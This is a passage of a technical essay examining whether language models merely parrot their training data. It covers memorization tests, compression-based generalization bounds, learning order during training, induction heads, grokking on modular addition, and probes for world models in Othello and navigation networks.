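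If a model relied on stored text, its loss would be much lower on its training passages than on new ones, as it is for a lookup table. Equal average loss on both is therefore strong evidence that the model does not rely on stored text. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from their training text, and real training text contains many. A model can also memorize a book such as *Harry Potter* without noticeably changing its average loss.

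Morris and colleagues argue that reproducing a passage doesn't necessarily show that a model memorized it, because models can complete text they never trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that some of this supposedly new text had near-duplicates in the training data, and that comparison with matched unseen passages can distinguish memorization from this kind of completion. Their reply is convincing for long passages, because models almost never produce unseen 50-token passages word for word.

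### An upper limit on the error

A good result on a finite test set could be luck. Statisticians can calculate an upper limit on a model's true error using only its training data and its size. Lotfi and colleagues applied this method to language models to find out whether they "simply parrot their training corpora".

Suppose somebody chooses a classifier before looking at any data. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error on *m* random examples comes out more than *t* below its true error is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. Training is different, because it selects the classifier after the examples have come in, from an immense number of candidates, and the winner may owe its score to luck. But a description of *C* bits can pick out at most $2^C$ classifiers. The chance that any of them is that lucky is therefore at most $2^C e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this equal to a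 small failure probability δ and solving for *t* gives the amount by which luck could have flattered the training error:

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The extra term 2 ln *C* allows for descriptions of every possible length and has little effect on the limit. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the training examples are drawn independently from the same source as the new cases.

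The linear digit classifier takes 62,800 bits to describe, is trained on 60,000 images, and typically gets about 8% of them wrong. With δ = 0.01, the numerator is 43,530 + 22 + 5, or about 43,560. Dividing by 120,000 gives 0.363, and the square root of that is 0.602. The classifier's true error is therefore at most 0.08 + 0.602, or about 68%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

| Method | Bits | Training error | Added for luck | True error at most |
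|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 62,800 | 8% | 60% | 68% |
| List of all training labels | 199,300 | 0% | 107% | no useful limit |
| LeNet-5, 8 bits per parameter | 480,000 | 0.35% | 167% | no useful limit |

A 68% limit on the error rate is very loose for a method that made 12% errors on the test set in 1998. But it guarantees that the classifier has found something that holds for new digits. There is no such guarantee for a list of the training labels, even though the list makes no mistakes on the training set. LeNet-5 is too large for either this kind of limit or the simple compression test to be informative, so the lack of a useful limit is not evidence of parroting.

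### What the limits show for language models

Language models are more difficult because they have many more parameters and the tokens within a document depend on one another. Lotfi and colleagues dealt with this dependence by counting each document as a single example, which left them with far fewer examples than tokens. To get the description short enough, they trained GPT-2 models by using gradient descent to adjust only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random procedure turned into changes to the weights.

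For GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the results were as follows.

| Measure on new documents | Guessing | Limit, compressed model | Limit, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right token isn't the model's first choice | 99.99% | 96.41% | 100% |
| Right token isn't among its first 100 | 99.80% | 58.34% | 100% |
| Loss in bits per token | 15.62 | 12.12 | 70.76 |

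(A loss has no natural ceiling, so for the last row they mixed a little uniform guessing into every prediction to create one.)

These were the first limits of this kind for language models that beat guessing. A model that had only stored its training documents could not have achieved them. But guessing is a low standard for text. The hundred most common words make up roughly half of ordinary English, so a fixed list of them would come close to the 58% in the table without using context. The researchers also shuffled the tokens within each training sequence. The limit for the model's first choice then no longer beat guessing, but those for its first hundred choices and for the loss still did. The limits prove that the compressed model learned something general, but this may be little more than which words are common and which tend to appear in the same documents.

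The compressed model also performed poorly. Its measured loss on new text was 10.53 bits per token, and its output was often ungrammatical. The ordinary GPT-2 had a measured loss of 4.35 bits per token and wrote decent sentences, but it had no useful limit.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) removed this drawback by counting single tokens as examples, using a form of the inequality that doesn't require them to be independent. The formula for the error rate depends on the number of bits in the model per training example. The linear digit classifier has about one bit per image. LLaMA2-70B, stored at 2 bits per weight, takes up 140 billion bits, and the researchers evaluated it on 1.2 trillion tokens, or 0.12 bits per token. In the formula, this ratio would add about 20 percentage points, compared with 60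 for the digit classifier.

They obtained limits better than guessing for models of up to 70 billion parameters. These models all write fluent text and needed no special training. The limits were looser for the versions of LLaMA post-trained for conversation than for the base models, as one would expect for a measure of next-token prediction.

The same paper also compared GPT-2 models that could see only the last *k* tokens with a Markov chain that also used the last *k*, which is in effect an n-gram model. For large *k*, GPT-2 had much better limits. An n-gram model relies on counts, and it has fewer examples of each sequence as the sequences get longer, while the network can still use what different sequences have in common. This comparison is more relevant to the stochastic parrot idea than the one with guessing, because n-gram models are the clearest case of a system that stitches together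 observed sequences.

A drawback of the change from documents to tokens is that the limit now covers only new continuations of contexts in the training text. If "The capital of France is" occurred in training, the limit applies to how well the model would predict the next word when other writers began the same way, but not to a paragraph with an opening that never occurred. Lotfi and colleagues answer that many continuations are possible after most contexts, so a model can't do well by storing only the one in its training text. They also estimated the quantity that their limit covers for GPT-2 models of different sizes, and found a correlation of almost 98% with accuracy on other language tasks. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because there were so few sizes of GPT-2 to compare.

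Researchers have since studied whether larger models depend more on stored text. In the first paper, the limit on the loss was slightly better for every larger GPT-2 than for the smallest, but the limits on the error rates showed no clear trend. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues studied models whose training text grows in proportion to their number of parameters. They predict that the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text shrinks as such models grow, partly because rounding the weights to a few bits harms larger models less. *Requential Coding* (2026) obtains better limits by encoding the model in fewer bits. It reports that when models of different sizes trained once on the same 2 billion tokens, the larger ones had both better limits and lower measured loss on new text.

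This is compatible with the finding that larger models recite more of their training text, because recited passages are a small part of that text. A larger model can store more novels and still get most of its advantage from patterns that also occur in new text.

All these limits apply only when the new text comes from the same source as the training text, so they don't cover languages or kinds of problems that the source doesn't contain.

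### Why storing rare cases helps with new ones

So far, every stored example has counted against a model, but Feldman claims that the best test scores require some memorization. This claim depends on how often different types of case occur.

In many datasets, a few types of example are common and a great many are rare. Feldman illustrates this with photographs of birds, which differ in species, angle and background. A training set will contain many types exactly once. If the label of such a bird can't be inferred from the other photographs, the learning algorithm must either store it or guess.

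Storing the label of a training example that is the only one of its type is useful if the type makes up about one in *n* of all cases, where *n* is the size of the training set. If the type is far rarer, the stored label will almost never be used. A learning method can't distinguish these situations from a single example, so its best policy is to store every such label, including those of oddities that will never come up again and even some that are wrong, as long as the given label is more likely to be right than any other.

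Feldman calculates how much error a method adds by not storing single cases. In one example, there are 50,000 types of case. The second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% will be the only one of their type. Each of these that the method fails to fit adds at least 0.47/*n* to its error on new cases, where *n* is the number of training examples. If there are ten equally common labels, guessing gets a tenth of these examples right anyway, so the total added error is about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points. The best possible error here is about 15%, so a method that doesn't store single cases would have an error of about 22%.

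Private training, which blocks such storage, provides some evidence for this. It lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points on MNIST, but from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a much more varied collection of photographed house numbers. Some of that loss may come from the random noise that private training adds rather than from rare cases.

Text has a long tail of rare cases too. A model can't work out from English grammar or the names of other capitals that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou. It has to store the connection, perhaps from a handful of documents, and can then predict the word in sentences nobody had written before. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Feldman's measure for language models, which compares a model's accuracy on a passage with and without that passage in its training text. They likewise conclude that memorizing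 rare examples improves performance on similar rare cases.

Lotfi and colleagues found a sign that language models contain both memorized facts and structured patterns. As they compressed a model further, its recall of the facts deteriorated faster than its recognition of the patterns. A pattern that covers many cases takes few bits per case, whereas each unrelated fact needs its own bits.

Feldman's argument is a better justification for storing a fact than for storing fifty tokens of a novel. To complete a new sentence about the capital of Burkina Faso, a model needs the city's name and a way to recognize that the sentence calls for it, however it is worded. The exact wording of the original article doesn't help with either. An exact copy is useful mainly for texts that people quote, such as the King James Bible, because the same words will appear again in new documents.

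## What a model picks up first and what it picks up later

A finished language model contains both general patterns and stored text, but its final weights don't show which came first. To find out, researchers test copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints. The order matters because the simplest things a model can learn from text are the counts of short sequences that an n-gram model stores, and a language model that never learned more than those would fit the critics' description well.

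### Averages first, then correlations

The simplest facts about a class of images are averages, such as the average brightness of each pixel across all handwritten 7s. Pairwise correlations are the next simplest, and describe whether two pixels tend to be bright together. Higher-order statistics describe how three or more pixels vary together.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, tested whether networks use these statistics in order. They made an artificial copy of the CIFAR10 photographs by generating random images that matched only the averages and pairwise correlations of each class. They trained two identical networks with the same starting weights, one on the real photographs and one on the copy, and then tested both on real photographs.

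For about the first 50 training steps, the two networks were equally accurate. So up to that point, the first network had gained nothing from real photographs beyond what averages and correlations could supply. The researchers also tried two copies that came from image generators and were more realistic. Networks trained on these matched the first network's accuracy for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

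Refinetti and colleagues followed the process exactly in a single unit that separates two box-shaped clouds of points with a straight line. At first, the unit's weights depend only on the difference between the averages of the two clouds. They then adjust to how widely each cloud spreads in each direction, and finally to the clouds' box shape, which brings the line close to the best possible position. The unit uses more information about the data to place the line at each stage, but its rule never becomes more complicated than a straight line.

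In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed this design by training networks only on real images and testing the checkpoints on artificial ones.

In one test, researchers edited images from one class as little as possible until their averages and correlations matched those of another class. A network that ignored the edit would almost never choose the new class, and one that guessed at random would choose it 10% of the time. After about 1,000 steps of training on CIFAR10, one modern network design chose the new class more than 40% of the time.

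In the other test, they kept only the simple statistics, by generating images that matched the averages and pairwise correlations of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. The fake MNIST digits are clearly recognizable. The fake house numbers are harder to recognize, and the fake CIFAR10 photographs look nothing like airplanes or frogs. Pairwise correlations therefore contain most of what distinguishes a 3 from an 8, which makes MNIST an unusually easy case.

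Early in training, networks classified the fakes well. Some networks were more accurate on images with every pixel drawn independently than on real ones. Accuracy peaked later on fakes that matched both the averages and the correlations than on fakes that matched only the averages. It then fell, often below chance, because the networks had come to depend on features that the fakes lacked. On MNIST, it hardly fell at all. Larger and smaller networks followed nearly the same curves.

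### The same order in text

Text has no pixels to average, but Belrose and colleagues prove that n-gram frequencies are the same kind of statistic. Suppose that the vocabulary is only "the", "cat" and "sat". Each position in a text then has three slots, and the slot for the token that occurs there holds a 1 while the other two hold 0. Averaged over many texts, the "the" slot at position 1 gives the share of texts that begin with "the". Multiplying two slots gives 1 only when both tokens are present, so

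$$\text{average of } x_{1,\text{the}} \times x_{2,\text{cat}} = \text{share of texts that begin with "the cat"}$$

Averages of single slots are thus the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams), averages of products of two slots are the frequencies of pairs, and so on. The tokens in a pair can have a gap between them, but the experiments used only adjacent pairs (bigrams). If language models learn in the same order as image networks, they should match unigram frequencies first, then bigram frequencies, then those of longer sequences.

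Belrose and colleagues tested this on EleutherAI's Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and have public checkpoints from throughout training. They counted how often each token and each pair of adjacent tokens appears in Pythia's training text, then generated artificial text from those counts. Unigram text contains each token in the right proportion but in random order. In bigram text, each token can plausibly follow the one before it, so every pair looks normal but the whole makes no sense.

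Pythia's loss on artificial unigram and bigram text fell steeply, reaching a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000. By then the models were using longer stretches of context, which help predict real text but are misleading in text that lacks longer patterns.

After that, the loss on artificial text fell again, unlike in the image experiments. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the models had begun to use the passage to work out what kind of text it was. In the largest model, early checkpoints predicted tokens about equally well throughout an artificial passage, while later ones predicted better as the passage went on. This evidence is only correlational, and the timing matches only loosely, because on bigram text the improvement within a passage appeared only after step 8,000, long after the loss had started to fall.

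Later work supports the general order. A 2025 study by Michaelov and colleagues found that language models' predictions resemble unigram frequencies very early in training, then bigram and then trigram frequencies, across model sizes and designs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Position*, which argues that researchers should study training as well as finished models. They caution that the apparent bias towards simple patterns may be a bias towards patterns that are common in the training data, because the simple patterns may just happen to be the common ones.

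### The bigram stage leaves a trace

A model's predictions stop resembling bigram frequencies early in training, but the model retains what it learned about them. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for a small set of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions with every other weight set to zero. They used gradient descent only to choose which trained weights to keep, not to change their values.

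They found such a set in every model they tried, up to a billion parameters. It had roughly 10 million weights regardless of model size, not counting the weights that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, 0.17% of the weights were enough. Token by token, this small set's losses had a correlation of 0.96 with a bigram model's, compared with 0.63 for the full network.

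A search like this can find patterns that the network doesn't use. Chang and Bergen got a weaker version of the result even from untrained networks. Their better evidence comes from removing the set of weights from trained models. The models then repeated a single common token, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same layers had almost no effect.

Part of a finished language model works much like a table of which word tends to follow which. The rest of the model depends on this part, but the model's predictions go well beyond it. The small set of weights reproduced these bigram frequencies best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had been closest to them. Later in training, reproducing them equally well took more weights, perhaps because the model had begun to use the same weights for subtler predictions.

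### How far n-gram rules match a trained model

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how much of a trained model's output fits more flexible n-gram rules. After "the tired dog", one rule uses the counts of what followed exactly those three words in the training text. Another drops "tired" and uses what followed "the dog". A third uses what followed "the", then any word, then "dog". With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 such rules.

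Nguyen tested two models, a 160-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories and a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For each token of some held-out text, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model had the same most likely next token.

| Rules allowed | Same top token as the model, children's stories | Same top token as the model, Wikipedia |
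|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: the longest recent sequence found in the training text | 57% | 44% |
| Best rule using the last few tokens exactly | 65% | 53% |
| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 71% | 59% |
| Best of all 378 rules | 79% | 68% |

Nguyen chose the rule for each token in the last row after looking at the model's answer, so the row supports the critics less strongly than it appears to. He calls the result a description of the predictions rather than an explanation, because the rules don't determine which one applies to a given token. The fixed rule can be applied without seeing the model's answer, and its predictions differ from the model's on more than half of the Wikipedia tokens.

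Matching the top token is also a lenient standard. On average, 27% of the best rule's probability would have to move to other tokens to match the model's probabilities for the stories, and 39% for Wikipedia. The models were small, and Nguyen accepts that writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics takes more than matching tokens against training text.

In the same measurements, the model's predictions moved closer to all the rules early in training. Later, they moved away from rules that used up to four tokens of context but kept approaching those that used six or seven.

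Nguyen also trained a model on the stories ten times, long enough that its loss on new stories began to rise. During training, its loss eventually rose on the training stories too when he gave it only the last few tokens. He thinks the model was memorizing long contexts in place of shorter patterns that would have carried over to new stories.

### The circuit that copies earlier patterns

N-gram rules rely on counts from the training text, so they can't capture anything a model picks up from the passage it is processing. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism that does use this passage. The mechanism consists of two attention heads, the transformer components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

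The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second head, called an induction head, compares the current token with these records. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier and the text has now reached "Mrs" again, the induction head finds the position with the record "Mrs", which is the start of "Dursley", and raises the probability that the token there comes next.

Olsson and colleagues identified such heads using sequences of random tokens that repeat. Because the tokens are random, the sequence almost certainly did not appear in the training data, so a table of stored sequences could not predict the second half. The circuit can, because it applies the same rule whatever the tokens are. It parrots in the most literal sense, but it copies from the current passage rather than the training text, and because its rule works on entirely new sequences, it meets the working criterion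 for learning.

The circuit also appears suddenly. The researchers compared a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage to measure how much it benefits from extra context. The difference was under 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, then reached about 0.4 by 5 billion and hardly changed after that. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gave the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the improvement left a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

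Some predictions became worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" after its first appearance, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had come before "Dursley". A copying rule would be expected to produce errors like this.

Olsson and colleagues had evidence beyond this timing that induction heads cause the improvement. Models with one layer, which can't chain two heads, never showed the improvement. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could form an induction head, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit of context.

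For large models, the evidence was correlational and sometimes came from only 15 checkpoints. The researchers note that something more general, such as the ability to combine layers, might have formed at the same time and caused both changes.

Later experiments on small models support the causal account. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network had to choose a label using two labelled examples in its context. It first picked one of the two labels at random, then suddenly reached 99.99% accuracy as induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 quantities to describe a small transformer's training. Three of them became large, and together these three make up an induction head. Training only these three produced nearly the same course of learning.

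The order is more complicated in large models, which sometimes learn a general copying rule before they memorize. Biderman and colleagues cite findings that a model's use of context can be limited to an early stage of training, and that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorized it in their weights.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Networks can also go from memorizing answers to learning a rule, and in one case researchers have worked out the rule in detail. The task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock because the count starts again after 12, so this is addition modulo 12. In addition modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

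In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs (about 3,830) for training and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in its input indicated that 57 comes after 56.

A table of the training pairs could only give random answers for unseen pairs, and would be right less than 1% of the time. A nearest-neighbour method would always be wrong, because it would copy the answer from a training pair that shares one number with the new pair, and changing only one of two numbers always changes their sum.

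The network soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is usually called grokking. Power and colleagues had first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several mathematical tasks.

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found in the trained weights treats numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network doesn't store angles directly. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

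$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

The model then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, so the right answer always scores highest. On an ordinary clock, if the right answer is 2, then 2 gets cos 0° = 1, 3 gets cos 30° = 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

With 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, so the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network avoids this by using several clocks that run at different speeds. On clock $k$, each hour moves the hand by $k/113$ of a turn. In the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the score of answer $c$ for the numbers $a$ and $b$ is approximately

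$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k = 14,\ 35,\ 41,\ 42,\ 52$$

where each $\alpha_k$ is a fixed weight. If all five weights were 1, the right answer would score 5, because every cosine is 1 when $c$ equals the sum. The answer next to it would score about −2, and the best of all the wrong answers, 16 places away, only about 2.6. A wrong answer can be close on one clock, but not on all five.

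This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the loss on unseen pairs. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five clock speeds from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

### What happens during the delay

Once the researchers had the formula, they could track the rule and the stored answers separately at each checkpoint. They measured the loss with only the five key frequencies kept, and again with those five removed. Both losses changed gradually long before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

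Nanda and colleagues distinguish three phases. The network first memorizes the training pairs, then forms the clock procedure while the stored answers are still present. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rises sharply only in the last phase, when the stored answers disappear. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other mathematical operations, likewise stresses that the responsible components arise before the sudden improvement. A model can therefore have partly learned a general rule before its test score shows it.

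The stored answers disappear because of weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step. A weight stays large only if training keeps increasing it to lower the loss. Each of the five clocks helps with all the training pairs, while a stored answer helps with only one, so weight decay presumably favours the clocks. In these experiments, the delayed success didn't occur without weight decay or something similar. The network has more than 200,000 parameters and the 3,830 answers take up only about 26,000 bits, so the answers can't be disappearing for lack of space.

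So one network started out close to a lookup table and ended up able to add pairs it had never trained on, though its training task, loss and data stayed the same. The description "it only predicts the next token" was true of the network both before and after this change.

### From small networks to large models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside networks, lists modular arithmetic among the results on toy models. The details vary even for such small tasks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism for the same addition task. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), the delay became less pronounced as networks had to add more numbers,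 from two to five. Other operations are also harder to explain exactly because not all of them have a neat formula to look for, as *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out.

Large language models also train differently from the addition network, which went through the same 3,830 examples thousands of times. A language model typically goes through most of its text about once and never comes close to a perfect score on it, so there is no stage at which the model as a whole has fitted its training data but still fails on new text. Individual skills might still develop after a delay, or suddenly, without showing up in the average loss. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found that smooth loss curves hide abrupt improvements in particular skills and that separating the loss by type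 of example reveals them.

Biderman and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which Chen and colleagues noticed that an internal representation of sentence structure formed suddenly during training, shortly before a language model's grammar improved. By changing when the representation formed, Chen and colleagues confirmed that it led to the improvement. Qin and colleagues found that models learned either the hierarchical structure of sentences or a surface pattern that usually gives the same answer, depending on how complex the sentences in the training text were.

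Biderman and colleagues report that language models memorize new text most readily 10 to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. This differs from the addition network, where memorization came first and then gave way to rules. They suggest that a model may not have learned enough about language at the very beginning to store a passage word for word. They also cite experiments in which more than half of the interventions that made a model produce memorized tokens relied only on components for general language modelling. This would explain why attempts to delete memorized text from a model often make it worse at everything else.

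## Models of a hidden situation learned from sequences

Much of what people write records something outside the text. A list of moves from a board game doesn't show the board, and driving directions don't include a map, but the board and the streets determine which moves and turns are possible. Researchers can test the 2021 parrot paper's claim that language models write without "any model of the world" by training a network only on such sequences and checking whether it represents the board or the streets internally.

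### Probes and interventions

A network's internal activity consists of the lists of numbers that its layers calculate for each token. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from this activity. To look for information about one square of a game board, they run the network on many games, save its activity after each move, and use an ordinary program to work out what was on the square at that moment. They then train the probe, a classifier, to predict the square's contents from the activity, and test it on examples it wasn't trained on.

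The simplest probe is linear. It works like the single-layer digit classifier, but its input is a list of activity values instead of pixels. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, so it can find information in a more complicated form. Barez and colleagues write that probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in network activity, including grammatical categories and sentence length. They caution that researchers still have to consider what they can conclude from the presence of this information.

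A successful probe is weak evidence on its own. Even if the network's activity contained only a copy of the moves so far, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of the game from its own training and work out the board. The network may also contain information that it doesn't use to make its predictions.

A stronger test is an intervention, in which researchers change the network's activity and check whether its output changes as predicted. For example, they might edit the activity until the probe reads a black disc where there was a white one, then let the network continue. If the network uses the information that the probe found, it should predict moves that are legal on the edited board. If the board was computed only by the probe, the network's predictions would not be expected to match the edited board.

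### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the move that placed it doesn't reveal its current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are already filled at the start). Each token begins as a random list of numbers, so nothing in the input indicates that B4 is next to C4, or that there is a board at all. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal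 moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

On new games, the first version's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The error rate was 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out recall of stored games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This network's error rate was 0.02%, so it meets the working criterion for learning.

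They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the share of squares the probes misclassified at the best layer of each network.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about half the time. The probes did better than that even on the untrained network, because random weights preserve some information about the moves. The 1.7% error on the trained network is about one wrong square per board. The same type of probe got about 16 squares wrong on the untrained network, so it couldn't work out the board from just any information about the moves. But a trained network might preserve that information in a form the probe can use more easily, so the comparison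 doesn't settle whether the network or the probe works out the board.

Li and colleagues therefore intervened. They chose a square, decided what it should contain, and repeatedly adjusted the activity $x$ to bring the probe's reading closer to the new board $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(\text{probe}(x),\,B')}{\partial x}$$

This is gradient descent again, with step size $\alpha$, but it adjusts the activity and keeps the weights of the network and the probe fixed. They repeated the edit in several successive layers because later layers also use activity from before the edit.

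If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most likely moves and counted how many legal ones were missing and how many illegal ones were included. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they didn't edit the network's activity. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No training game could have contained these positions, so the network must have combined its representation of the squares with something like the rules for legal moves.

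### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that Othello-GPT stored the board in a simple form. Earlier linear probes, trained to tell black discs from white, never got above 75% of squares right, which had suggested that the form was complicated. The new linear probes were trained to tell whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. They were right for up to 99.6% of squares, or about one mistake in every four boards.

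The difference makes sense given what a weighted sum can compute. Black moves on odd-numbered turns, so a disc is black if it belongs to the current player on an odd turn or to the opponent on an even one. A probe that gets the colour from ownership and turn has to detect when exactly one of two conditions holds, and a single weighted sum can't do that. Ownership is also more useful for predicting moves, because the same rule then applies on every turn.

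This discovery made the intervention much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one fixed list of numbers, taken from the probe, to the activity in each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and editing a square to make it empty reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. The probe itself is unlikely to explain these results, since a linear probe is too simple to track discs as they flip.

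Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They concluded that all seven had learned the board's layout and represented it in very similar ways.

### Programs for a grid robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied a language model trained on programs in a simplified form of Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The five commands are move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text showed five grids before a program ran, the same five grids after it ran, and then the program itself. The texts did not include the states of the grids while the program was running.

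Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time, up from about 10% halfway through training and 25% at three-quarters. Jin and Rinard used probes to test whether the model's activity reflected the robot's situation partway through each program, specifically its direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes' scores rose as the model got better at writing programs.

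These probes might have learned what each command does and tracked the robot themselves, using activity that held only a list of the commands so far. Jin and Rinard controlled for this by changing what the commands do. They reran the same programs with left and right turns swapped, then with all five commands reassigned, and trained new probes to read the resulting situations from the *original* activity. A probe that works from only a list of commands should be able to learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

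| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small nonlinear | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger nonlinear | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the altered meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model itself represents part of what its programs do. The result supports this, but the effect is small for the strongest probe, which still scored 76.1% on programs whose commands had all changed. Much of its 82.3% score may therefore come from the probe's own computation. How much is unclear, because the new probes could have got some of their answers by converting the true situation into the altered one. Swapping left and right, for instance, mostly mirrors the robot's path.

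Jin and Rinard changed what the probe had to learn but, unlike the Othello researchers, did not change the model's activity. Their experiment shows that information about the robot is present in the model and grows as the model improves, but not that the model uses it to write programs.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

A network can predict legal moves without keeping track of the situation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a model that always gives each column equal probability will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it has no information about the board.

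They proposed two stricter tests based on a theorem about systems with a finite number of states. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations must be legal after both, so the first test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after each. If the sequences lead to different states, at least one continuation, possibly many moves long, must be legal after one but not the other, so the second test checks whether the model finds the continuations that distinguish the two states.

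Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on routes between taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The transformers never received the street map, which had 4,580 intersections. When given a new pair of points, the transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. A probe could read the current intersection from that transformer's activity in 91% of cases.

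Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello networks from the 2022 study. The last column of the table shows how often a complete route or game was legal when each of the network's choices had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one.

| Network's training data | Same place, same continuations | Distinguishing continuations found | Legal with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 8% |
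| Taxi, shortest routes in varying traffic | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Othello, random legal games | 98% | 100% | 97% |

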